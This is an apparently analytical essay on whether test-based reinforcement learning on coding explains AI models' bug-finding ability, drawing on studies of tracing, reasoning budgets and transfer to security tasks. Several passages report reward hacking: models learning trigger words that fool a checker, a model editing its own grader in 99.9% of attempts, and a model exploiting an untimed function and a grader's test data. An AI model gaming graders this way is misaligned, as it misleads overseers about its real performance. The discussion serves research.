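Because the flawed read_name passes its tests, it gets the same advantage as a corrected version, so the training does not reward the model for distinguishing the two. The same is true of any flaw that no test exercises. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that a program can meet its functional requirements and still have security flaws.

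A related gap is in handling hostile inputs. Many training problems come from programming contests, where the problem statement limits the input, for example to a list of at most 100,000 numbers, and the tests respect those limits. Good contest tests do include awkward cases, like an empty list or the largest permitted number, and Wang and colleagues dropped problems whose tests covered such cases poorly. Training on the remaining problems gives a model some practice at finding unusual inputs that would break its code, but much less at working out what happens when somebody breaks the rules on purpose, for instance by sending a message with a false length.

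The reward also never depends on judging that code is safe, because a coding task ends with new or changed code. The model therefore gets no practice at reading a correct function and reporting that it found nothing wrong. o3's 28 false positives in Heelan's experiment are roughly what one would expect after such training, though they could have other causes. According to Masud and colleagues, vulnerability detection often can't be checked reliably by running code, so researchers who want to reward it directly have mostly relied on labelled examples.

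### Faulty tests

Many test suites also accept wrong code or reject correct code. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors in automatic rewards. The original tests for MBPP, a popular set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of base-model answers that stricter tests rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of these answers were wrong. An automated attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Tests that language models wrote for repair tasks tended to make the opposite error, as 61.9% were defective and rejected the correct patch.

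The effect on training depends on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. Suppose the errors are random, and let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that pass and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that fail. The learning signal then shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Tests that pass 10% of wrong answers and fail 20% of correct ones have a J of 0.7. In theory, the model still learns in the right direction as long as J is above zero, just more slowly. In practice, the harm can be greater. Gupta and Joshi report a code-writing experiment in which a model scored 20.8 after training with clean tests. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when the tests erred mostly by failing correct answers and 14.6 when they erred mostly by passing wrong ones.

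Incomplete tests seem to do less harm than expected. Training on the leaky MBPP tests raised training reward by about 8 points but barely changed the model's accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrongly accepted code didn't grow over 800 steps. Similarly, if the tests don't check for a security flaw, the model may well learn neither to write insecure code nor to notice the flaw.

Errors that a model can trigger reliably are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in the checker for a set of arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model improved for a while and then stalled. When the accepted word was "python", the model came to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as its supposed output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The results can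 be just as bad when a model can edit the program that grades it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small model edited the grader in 99.9% of its attempts and properly solved only 1.2% of the problems.

### Does gaming a grader teach bug-finding?

In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, uberdavid argues that the security skill came from faulty graders. On this view, heavy reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding and violating assumptions that its task designers took for granted, and finding an unknown vulnerability takes the same pattern of thought.

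The evidence is a list of incidents from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. In one, the model noticed that a benchmark didn't time a certain function and moved all the relevant computation into it. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. These incidents resemble security work and show that the model could find weaknesses in a grader, but a model that had learned to read systems closely by some other means would behave the same way. uberdavid presents the essay as "informed speculation" and acknowledges that Anthropic hasn't confirmed the training that the essay assumes.

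The controlled experiments don't give the conjecture much support. The models that Egashira and colleagues trained had no access to the checker's code. They found the trigger words by trial and error and learned a style of answering without analyzing the checker. Other exploits in Gupta and Joshi's review are similarly crude, such as submitting an empty answer or a stock opening phrase. In one study where models could overwrite their tests, only two of eight learned to do it through reinforcement learning alone.

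Larger models in richer environments may find subtler exploits and learn more from them. Researchers could test the conjecture by training two copies of a model, one with exploitable graders and one with repaired graders, and comparing how many flaws each finds in unfamiliar code. uberdavid cites no such experiment.

### SWE-RL: learning from real bug fixes

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, report a study at Meta in which reinforcement learning on bug repair did improve tracing. They measured tracing with CRUXEval. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, and according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its creators kept only functions that an undergraduate-level programmer could work out mentally. This invented function is of a similar kind:

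```python
def f(s):
    t = ""
    for c in s:
        if c not in t:
            t = c + t
    return t
```

In an output question, the model has to work out what f("banana") returns, which is "nab". In an input question, it has to find an argument that makes f return "nab", such as "banana" or "ban". Input questions are closer to finding vulnerabilities, because a bug hunter often starts with a bad outcome and works backwards to an input that causes it.

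Wei and colleagues built the training tasks from pull requests (proposed code changes with their discussion) that fixed reported bugs in public GitHub projects. The model received the bug report, the full contents of every file the developer had changed, and some related files the developer had left alone. It had to reason about the problem and then write the edits. Earlier versions of the model, trained without the unchanged files, had learned to edit every file they received.

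The team trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,600 steps. Each step used 32 problems with 16 attempts each, so the model made about 820,000 attempts in total. In one printed example of its reasoning, the model considers whether a line that splits up a text is the cause, rules it out, and then finds the problem in a second piece of code that builds the same kind of object. The training could plausibly strengthen this sort of hypothesis checking.

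However, the reward didn't come from running tests. An edit in the wrong format earned −1. Any other edit earned a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its text matched the developer's real patch, as measured by a standard Python tool for comparing sequences. Suppose the real patch adds the correct check to read_name. Comparing only that line with two alternatives gives these scores:

| Line written by the model | Does it fix the bug? | Similarity to the real patch |
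|---|---|---|
| `if (n > msg_len - 1) return -1;` | Yes | 1.00 |
| `if (n > msg_len) return -1;` | No, it can still read one byte too many | 0.93 |
| `if (msg_len <= n) return -1;` | Yes | 0.85 |

The faulty check earns a higher reward than the correct check written in different words. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward measures text similarity, not whether two patches do the same thing. They chose it because running tests for millions of real projects is expensive and often impossible. When they rewarded only exact matches, the model almost never earned a reward and improved less.

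The trained model solved 41.0% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. At answer time, the team generated 500 patches per problem and used tests written by the model to choose one. With 20 patches per problem, the score was 33.6%.

A simpler comparison gave each model the right files and allowed it one attempt. The original Llama solved 5.4%, but only 12.2% of its edits were in the correct format, so a good part of the gain from training was probably just better formatting. A supervised baseline is a more useful comparison. It learned to imitate worked examples based on the same pull requests, along with general coding and chat data. It solved 29.6%, and the reinforcement learning model solved 34.8%.

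Wei and colleagues also tested all three models on tasks outside the training domain:

| Benchmark | Original Llama | Supervised baseline | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (writing functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, from instructions | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completing code | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, predicting inputs | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
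| CRUXEval, predicting outputs | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict about answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient about answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The reinforcement learning model gained 13.6 points on predicting outputs and 11.1 on predicting inputs. With 800 functions, these gains are too large to plausibly be due to chance. Practice at repairing real bugs greatly improved the model's answers on a standard tracing benchmark, and possibly its ability to trace code.

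The supervised baseline complicates the explanation. Wei and colleagues write that it got worse on average, but that depends on how mathematics is marked. Its average across the five subject areas fell by about 1.3 points with strict marking and rose by about 0.7 with lenient marking. It improved a great deal on CRUXEval, where its score for predicting outputs was within 0.4 points, or about three functions, of the reinforcement learning model's. The gap for predicting inputs was larger, at 3.2 points, but could still be chance. Most of the improvement in tracing therefore came with imitation too, probably because both kinds of training give practice at reasoning through code before answering. Wei and colleagues say that their trained model puts more thinking into each problem, so the scores may also reflect longer reasoning.

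SWE-RL is good evidence that post-training on ordinary bug fixes can improve a model's ability to trace code. It is weak evidence about test-based rewards, because no test result affected the model's weights.

### Tracing before and after training with tests

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CodeRL+*, measured how well models trained with rewards from tests could trace code. They gave a model a program and an input and asked for the final value of every variable. After training with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards, models improved by only 4%. In one example from the paper, a model failed to follow a variable through a loop both before and after the training.

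Jiang and colleagues then added tracing exercises to the training. Whenever one of the model's own programs failed its tests, they recorded the final values of the program's variables and had the model predict them. The reward was the share of variables the model got right, so four correct values out of five earned 0.8. These exercises made up 40% of each batch, and the rest were normal coding problems with test-based rewards. The researchers report that the new method beat the alternatives they tried by 15.5% on predicting what code returns and by 4.6% on writing code.

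They had a reason to look for weaknesses in ordinary test-based training, since the weakness motivates their own method. But Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), who didn't have that motive, got a similar result in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their experiment came close to the ideal one for premise 1. They trained separate copies of the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain. The domains included mathematics, science, code and what they call simulation. In the code domain, an answer earned a reward only if it passed all the tests. Simulation consisted of predicting the outputs or inputs of code snippets without running them.

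Only the copies that practised simulation improved meaningfully at it, while those that practised writing code against tests did not. Mathematics, code and science, by contrast, all benefited from training on other domains. Cheng and colleagues explain this by suggesting that models had seen plenty of those three subjects in pretraining but little simulation. However, three thousand problems is a small amount of training, and a weak effect could become visible with a hundred times as many.

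The kind of coding task may explain why the results of SWE-RL and Cheng and colleagues appear to conflict. To solve a contest problem, a model writes a new program, often following a familiar method, and may not need to trace much code. To repair a bug, it has to read unfamiliar code and work out why it misbehaves. If this is right, whether a model practises reading or writing code matters more than whether its reward comes from tests, and bug repair should prepare it better for finding vulnerabilities than programming contests do. This remains a guess, because SWE-RL also used a larger model that had already been through post-training, and gave it far more practice.

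### Results stage by stage

Developers usually report results only for the finished model, but Wang and colleagues tested theirs after every training stage. The table shows the share of problems solved on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent contest problems, and on SWE-bench Verified.

| Stage | Source of the reward | 8B, contest | 8B, real bugs | 14B, contest | 14B, real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
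| Supervised fine-tuning | None | 56.7 | 26.1 | 63.1 | 34.5 |
| Human preferences | Reward model | 67.2 | 28.2 | 72.3 | 38.8 |
| Following instructions | Mainly rule checks | 66.7 | 28.3 | 72.7 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | 67.4 | 30.6 | 72.4 | 39.7 |
| Contest programming | Tests | 71.5 | 31.6 | 74.8 | 39.6 |
| Software repair | Similarity to the real patch | 71.1 | 37.2 | 74.6 | 43.1 |

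Training with tests raised the contest scores by 4.1 and 2.4 points. The earlier stage based on human preferences raised them by 10.5 and 9.2, even though Wang and colleagues had excluded contest problems and mathematics from it. They attribute these gains to less rambling and repetition, which left the model more tokens to finish its reasoning before reaching the limit. A model can therefore improve a lot at coding without practicing it, and without obviously understanding code any better.

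The comparison between stages isn't quite fair, because the order was fixed and later stages had less room for improvement. The small effect of contest training on real bugs is more informative about premise 1. On SWE-bench Verified, contest training raised the 8B model's score by one point and lowered the 14B model's by 0.1. The final stage, which trained directly on repair, raised their scores by 5.6 and 3.5 points, respectively.

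That final stage didn't run any code either. A second language model judged whether the new patch did the same thing as the developer's, and its confidence was used as the reward. Wang and colleagues explain that running tests for real software requires a separate container for each project, which had limited earlier work to about 10,000 tasks. None of their benchmarks measures tracing, so their results are only indirect evidence about premise 1. The results suggest that the skills a model gains from writing contest solutions may be fairly narrow.

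### Practising tracing directly

Some developers train tracing directly rather than relying on tests to teach it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* first trains a model to imitate step-by-step descriptions, in ordinary language, of what programs do as they run. The model then learns to predict program output and solve contest problems through reinforcement learning on both tasks at once. The prediction task uses solutions that strong language models wrote for contest problems, run on the problems' public test inputs. These programs were chosen because the trained model is meant to simulate its own solutions before submitting them and correct the ones that look wrong.

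Meta's Code World Model also learned from records of how variables changed from line to line as Python programs ran. We therefore can't infer from its high CRUXEval score what test-based rewards would have achieved on their own.

A model can also make its own exercises through bug-planting self-play. It introduces a bug into a working program so that at least one test fails, then repairs the program, without knowing what changed, until the tests pass again. Tests can check both tasks automatically. To plant a subtle bug, a model has to predict which parts of the program's behaviour will change and which will stay the same, so planting bugs rewards tracing more directly than writing a program does. Self-play also comes close to rewarding the search for flaws, although each flaw in the exercise is detected by some test. A self-play experiment would support premise 1 only if it measured tracing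 before and after training, because a better repair rate could come from other skills.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method for training a model to write both programs and tests. Tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way were about as useful for training a larger model as tests known to be correct. To write a correct test, a model has to work out what a program should return for a given input. This resembles tracing, except that the model starts from a description of the program instead of its code.

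### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1, in its strict form, says that rewarding a model for code that passes tests improves its ability to trace code execution. The evidence for this is weak. The mechanism is plausible, because tracing seems to help models pass tests. But of the two experiments that measured the effect most directly, one found a small gain and the other found no meaningful gain. The large gains on tracing benchmarks came from practice at tracing itself or from learning to repair real bugs with a different kind of reward.

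The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic train larger models on far more tasks, and a small incentive to trace code could add up over that training. Results on short Python functions also may not carry over to the C code of an operating system. On a multilingual version of CRUXEval, models trained on Python often did poorly in other languages.

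It is much easier to defend the broader premise that post-training on ordinary coding work, including repair and output prediction, improves tracing. This premise would support the larger argument almost as well, because none of this training needs to mention security. But it would mean that the improvement comes less from tests than from tasks that make a model read code and work out what it does.

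## The separate effect of longer reasoning at answer time

SWE-RL did not determine whether its model had become better at tracing code or just reasoned for longer before answering. The same uncertainty applies to the bugs that reasoning models have found in real software, because a reasoning model usually differs from an older model in three ways. Reinforcement learning has changed its weights, it writes more reasoning tokens in each attempt, and its users often give it many attempts, as Heelan did when he ran o3 a hundred times on the same code. A claim that training improved the model's bug-finding skill concerns only the change in weights.

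A comparison between two products can mix all three. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.6% on a security test called CVE Rediscovery, while its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, scored 78.3%. Anthropic ran both at their highest effort setting, but one model may use many more tokens at that setting than the other, so the 11-point gain may not come from training.

Comparing a single model with reasoning on and off is more informative than comparing different models, because the weights stay the same and any difference comes from the extra tokens. But reinforcement learning has already changed those weights, so the comparison can't show what the training contributed. Turning reasoning off also rarely eliminates it, since the model can still reason in its visible answer.

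### Thinking on and off in CyberGym

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, made this comparison on real vulnerabilities. Their benchmark contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, mostly in C and C++, that OSS-Fuzz found and the maintainers then fixed. An agent receives the code from before the fix, a working copy of the program and a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can test and revise its inputs. An attempt succeeds only if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one, which shows that it triggered this particular flaw.

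The task is therefore to reproduce a known vulnerability, and the description usually gives its approximate location and cause. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% without it. Even with the description, the agent has to do a good deal of tracing to work out what input will get from the program's entry point to the faulty line, in codebases with a median size of 387,000 lines.

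Wang and colleagues compared reasoning modes on a random subset of 300 flaws, allowing each agent 100 steps in either mode. GPT-5 succeeded on 23 flaws (7.7%) with minimal reasoning effort and 66 (22.0%) with high effort, a difference much too large to be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B improved only modestly when thinking was on.

The small gains may be due more to the token limits than to the models. The two Claude models had a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens, and Qwen's limit on total output rose from 2,048 to 4,096. Meta's Code World Model used over half that on a single short function, so 2,048 tokens isn't much for following a path through a real project. The researchers also turned off tool use for the Claude models in this comparison, because at the time these models did their extended thinking only after a user's message, not after a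 tool returned output. The experiment shows that a little extra reasoning helped these three models slightly, but not how they would have done with an allowance like GPT-5's.

GPT-4.1, which has no separate thinking mode, reproduced 141 flaws (9.4%) on the full benchmark, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reproduced 117 (7.8%). A gap of that size could easily be chance. The changes OpenAI made between the two models therefore gave GPT-5 no visible advantage on this task until it could reason at length. Reasoning models can also score poorly. OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 2.5% at medium effort, largely because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation.

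Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search for unknown flaws in 431 projects, without any descriptions to work from. GPT-5 at high effort found 22 flaws and GPT-4.1 found 7. This result is the closest to vulnerability discovery, but it compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. A third run with GPT-5 at minimal effort would have shown how much of the lead came from longer reasoning. Judging from the reproduction scores, most of it probably did.

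Making more attempts can help about as much as reasoning for longer. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 in four different agent frameworks (the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results). The frameworks had similar success rates, but together they reproduced 18.4% of the flaws, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. This is fairly close to the result from one try with GPT-5 at high effort, even though GPT-4.1 is an older model that didn't reason at length.

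More recently, Anthropic reported scores on the CyberGym security benchmark of 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the security chapter in Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic ran its security benchmarks with extended thinking off but gave the models a "think" tool for reasoning between steps. The improvement therefore didn't depend on extended thinking, although Mythos Preview may have used the "think" tool more or better.

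### How extra tokens could help with tracing

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer immediately whether read_name can read past the end of a message, it must work out the values of n and msg_len within that computation. If it first writes "n is 200 here and msg_len is 2", it can read both values at later steps instead of working them out again. This could determine whether it tracks a value correctly along a path through ten functions.

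Longer reasoning also lets a model reconsider an assumption, such as that an earlier function has already checked the length. And it lets the model trace two paths and compare them, as o3 had to do to find the logoff bug in ksmbd.

In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this idea on real programs. They ran a fuzzer on 16 C and C++ programs and recorded each time an input made the program take a branch that no earlier input had reached. An agent then receives the source code and one of these branches, and has to write an input that makes the program take it. This requires working backwards from a line of code to an input, which is a large part of bug hunting. The agent doesn't need to judge which code is dangerous, because the branch needn't contain a bug.

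The 60 tasks come in two versions. In one, the agent gets no feedback on its input. In the other, it can ask a checker how close the input came. Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on both versions at three effort levels:

| Reasoning effort | No feedback: reached the right function | No feedback: took the branch | Feedback: reached the right function | Feedback: took the branch |
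|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 34 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 47 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| Medium | 33 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| High | 37 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

High effort gave the best result in both versions, but with one run per task, the evidence is weak. Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.10 for high against low effort without feedback, and about 0.17 with feedback. For high against medium effort without feedback, p is about 0.02, but medium effort had scored below low effort, which is probably noise. In the main experiment, the same model at its default effort took only one branch without feedback. Shi and colleagues advise caution about the effect of effort.

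More effort hardly changed how often the agent got to the right function, but it increased how often the agent then satisfied the condition guarding the branch. Without feedback, this share rose from 12% at low effort to 30% at high effort, and with feedback it rose from 32% to 50%. Finding the right function takes a rough idea of the route through the program, whereas satisfying the condition means working out exact values along the way. One would expect written intermediate steps to help with working out those values, so I'd count this as modest support for the idea, given how small the numbers are.

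Feedback mattered at least as much as reasoning effort. Across seven models at default effort, feedback raised the average success rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. GLM-5.1 took more branches at low effort with feedback than at high effort without it. In the records that Shi and colleagues examined, models in successful runs used the checker's scores to revise their guesses. Without feedback, models sometimes stopped after a near miss because they had no sign that the guess was wrong, so room for more reasoning was of limited use.

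### What token budgets measure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested much larger amounts of computation, but its token budgets count everything a model reads and writes during an attempt. This includes its reasoning, tool output and the earlier conversation, which it rereads at each step. A model that submits a wrong answer can also use the rest of its budget to try again. A larger budget therefore allows more experiments and more attempts as well as longer reasoning.

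*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) uses results from ten models, ranging from o3 to Mythos Preview, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises where the model has to recover a hidden string. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit, but the threshold was low. A model counted as improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points when the budget doubled from 25 to 50 million.

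AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled:

$$S(T) \approx a + b\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $a$ is a constant and $b$ is the gain per doubling. To illustrate what is at stake, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That would be a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5 points each. The next 5 points would cost another 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget went from 10 to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 per run.

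A model can look incapable of a task when it has only run out of tokens. But larger token budgets can't explain most of the progress between model generations. In a separate study, AISI tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. With the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These figures don't transfer directly to bug-finding, because attacking a network is a different task from finding flaws in source code, and GPT-4o presumably used less of its budget for reasoning.

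McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer output tokens, including reasoning tokens, to solve the capture-the-flag tasks than older models did. This held when they looked only at tasks that every model could solve. The newer models also solved harder tasks, and did so more consistently. These results are harder to explain by longer reasoning alone. The newer models seem to get more out of each token, which has to come from their weights or from the way the agent framework uses the models.

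### Where longer reasoning doesn't help

A larger token budget often helps little on ordinary software tasks. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming tasks, from the usual 16 million tokens to 30 million, and the models' scores rose by 0.3 points on average. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI found that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and very little when feedback is missing or slow.

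A model can make more tool calls and still complete fewer tasks. In SWE-Test, Kimi-K2.6 made a median of 68 tool calls in its developer's own agent framework and succeeded on 16.7% of tasks. In Terminus 2, a neutral framework, it made a median of over 240 and succeeded on 3.7%. For this model, the choice of framework made about as much difference as raising effort from low to high did for GLM-5.1, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons that change both framework and effort.

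The highest effort setting isn't always the best one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 notes that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. *Brain the Size of a Planet*, a practitioner's blog post, tested 26 combinations of model, context size and effort on sorting true security reports from false ones, and concludes that more reasoning was generally but not always better. The post is informal evidence, but it covers the part of bug-finding where false alarms matter most.

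False alarms are a serious weakness of current models. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), models judged whether individual functions were vulnerable. On C code, four of six leading models flagged nearly every function, so they caught at least 95% of the vulnerable ones, but at most 58% of the functions they flagged were vulnerable. The paper's own specialised model had the best overall score on the task using 218 tokens per function, while Claude Sonnet used 3,961, about eighteen times as many, and scored lower. Because this compares different models, it can't show that the extra tokens caused any false alarms, and the specialised model's developers had an obvious interest in the result.

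Models that reason at length can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (2026) scored models first on whether they called the code vulnerable and then on whether they had identified the actual flaw. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flaws caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all reasoning models, scored around 60 to 65% on the verdict but only about 29 to 50% when the explanation also had to be right. Telling a model which class of vulnerability to look for, as Heelan's prompt did for o3, generally improved its explanations.

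Longer reasoning cannot fix some errors. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause and found that missing context from other functions was a major one. If a check on msg_len sits in a function that the model never sees, the model can still be wrong about whether the check exists, however long it reasons. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained to detect vulnerabilities, also attributes many of the model's false alarms to missing context. It adds that identifying a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of parallel threads, typically requires running the program. However, o3 found the logoff bug, a race condition, by reading the code, so running the program is not always necessary.

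This evidence doesn't include a simple experiment that gives one model a set of flawed functions and their corrected versions, varies only the model's reasoning effort, and counts the bugs it finds and the false alarms at each level. More reasoning might help the model rule out a suspected bug, or it might lead the model to convince itself of one that isn't there.

### Two causes that may not add up

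A defender of the reinforcement learning explanation can reasonably reply that GPT-5 gained 14 points from longer reasoning only because reinforcement learning had taught it to use the extra tokens well. The same kind of training had lengthened DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers. On this view, longer reasoning is one of the ways the training works rather than a rival explanation.

To test this, one would need four measurements on the same model: before and after reinforcement learning, with short and with long reasoning. Write $S$ for the success rate in each case. The interaction between the two causes is then

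$$I = (S_{\text{after, long}} - S_{\text{after, short}}) - (S_{\text{before, long}} - S_{\text{before, short}})$$

For GPT-5, the first bracket, the gain from longer reasoning, is 22.0 − 7.7 = 14.3 points. If the same model would also have gained 14.3 points from longer reasoning before reinforcement learning, $I$ is zero, and longer reasoning helps equally with or without the training. If it would have gained nothing, $I$ is 14.3, and the gain required both the training and longer reasoning, so it can't be divided into a share for each.

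The studies above fill only half of the table:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | No measurement on the same model. GPT-4.1, at 9.4% on CyberGym, is a rough stand-in | No measurement |
| After reinforcement learning | GPT-5 at minimal effort: 7.7% on CyberGym. GLM-5.1 at low effort: 6.7% on SWE-Test without feedback | GPT-5 at high effort: 22.0% on CyberGym. GLM-5.1 at high effort: 18.3% on SWE-Test without feedback |

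GPT-4.1 is a poor substitute for GPT-5 before its reinforcement learning, because it's a different model and OpenAI may well have used some reinforcement learning on it too. It's also hard to test long reasoning without reinforcement learning. Researchers could prompt a base model to reason at length, but it may ramble or repeat itself. They could also train it to imitate examples of long reasoning. VulnLLM-R was trained this way, but its examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are reasoning models themselves, so the effects of reinforcement learning would carry over through the examples.

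There is some indirect evidence that training and answer-time budget interact. AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onwards gained more from large budgets than earlier models did, with the same type of agent framework. They write that until recently, a larger budget mostly just added cost, because models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from a failure. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is an obvious possible reason for the improvement, but larger models or better pretraining could also explain it.

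I think the defender is probably right that the two causes interact, but this supports the case for reinforcement learning in general much more than the specific claim about coding tasks and tests. A model could learn to reason usefully at length from mathematics and then apply the habit to code. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics carried over to writing code. A fair test would be to train two copies of a model, one on coding tasks with tests and one on mathematics, and give both the same number of reasoning tokens when they look for flaws. If the copy trained on code found more flaws, longer reasoning couldn't explain the difference.

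## Whether training on ordinary coding carries over to security tasks

Ordinary coding practice doesn't include searching for vulnerabilities, so the explanation needs a skill learned on one kind of task to improve a model's results on another. Researchers call this transfer. The simplest measure of it is

$$T = S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}$$

where $S$ is a model's score on security tasks before and after it trains on coding tasks. T can be negative, because training on one task can damage a model's ability to do another.

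A clean test would compare a model with a copy that has had extra coding training. That training would exclude security tasks, so that the copy couldn't improve by practising them directly. The score would measure how well each version finds bugs in code without being told where to look, and a crash or an expert would confirm what it reports. Both versions would also need to be capable of attempting the test, and small models often aren't.

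Such a test bears on premises 1 and 2 together. If T is zero, either the coding practice didn't improve the model's tracing or better tracing didn't help it find flaws, and telling which would require measuring tracing separately. If T is positive, the gain might still come from something other than tracing, such as a better ability to navigate large projects.

### Bug-fixing models in security contests

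The most direct published comparison is in *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Amazon and Monash University. The team mainly wanted to train models on security exercises, but they also tested two models specialised in ordinary software engineering, SWE-agent-LM-7B and SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers of these two models made them by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, Alibaba's coding model, on recorded sessions of an agent working through software-engineering tasks.

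Zhuo and colleagues gave each model a Linux terminal, up to 40 turns and one attempt at each of 323 capture-the-flag tasks from three benchmarks. The percentages they report correspond to these counts for the 32B models:

| Benchmark | Level | Tasks | Qwen2.5 32B | SWE-agent-LM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 91 | 62 (68.1%) | 31 (34.1%) |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 9 (4.7%) | 8 (4.2%) |
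| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 4 (10.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |
| All three | | 323 | 75 (23.2%) | 41 (12.7%) |

SWE-agent-LM-7B solved none of the 323 tasks, while the 7B comparison model solved 10.8%. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the skills for debugging and completing code do not transfer to security, which in their view requires deeper exploration, vulnerability detection and familiarity with specialised tools. They had a reason to welcome this result, because it supports their case for training models directly on security.

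It isn't entirely clear which model *Cyber-Zero* compared with the bug-fixing models. The paper calls it Qwen2.5-Instruct, which would make it a general-purpose relative of those models, but cites the technical report for Qwen2.5-Coder. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), by the same five researchers, lists identical scores and labels them Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct. The second label is probably right. If so, the comparison is between the bug-fixing models and the models they were trained from, as a clean test requires, and T is −10.5 points for the 32B model.

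A negative T differs from a lack of transfer, which would have left the score unchanged. The bug-fixing model solved 34 fewer tasks than the comparison model, and 31 of those were on the high-school set. On the two harder benchmarks, it solved 10 of 232 tasks and the comparison model solved 13, which is no real difference. So the extra training seems to have weakened some ability the model needed for easy tasks. Zhuo and colleagues inspected the 7B model's sessions and found that it had basic trouble following instructions, which they attributed to severe overfitting to software-engineering work. A model with that problem would score zero even if it could trace code well.

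The damage was also easy to repair. After the same fine-tuning on security sessions, the 7B bug-fixing model scored 16.7% and its comparison model 16.8%, so the original failure is probably weak evidence about the model's security ability. At 32B, the scores were 26.3% and 27.9%. If bug-fixing practice had given the models a hidden advantage in security, they should have scored higher than their comparison models once they could follow instructions again, but neither size did.

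The exercises are a poor stand-in for auditing code. Of the 91 high-school tasks, where nearly all of the gap arose, only two involve exploiting a compiled program and two involve attacking a website. The rest are miscellaneous puzzles, reverse engineering, cryptography and digital forensics. Reverse engineering requires working out what a program does, so skill at tracing should help, but the published scores aren't broken down by category.

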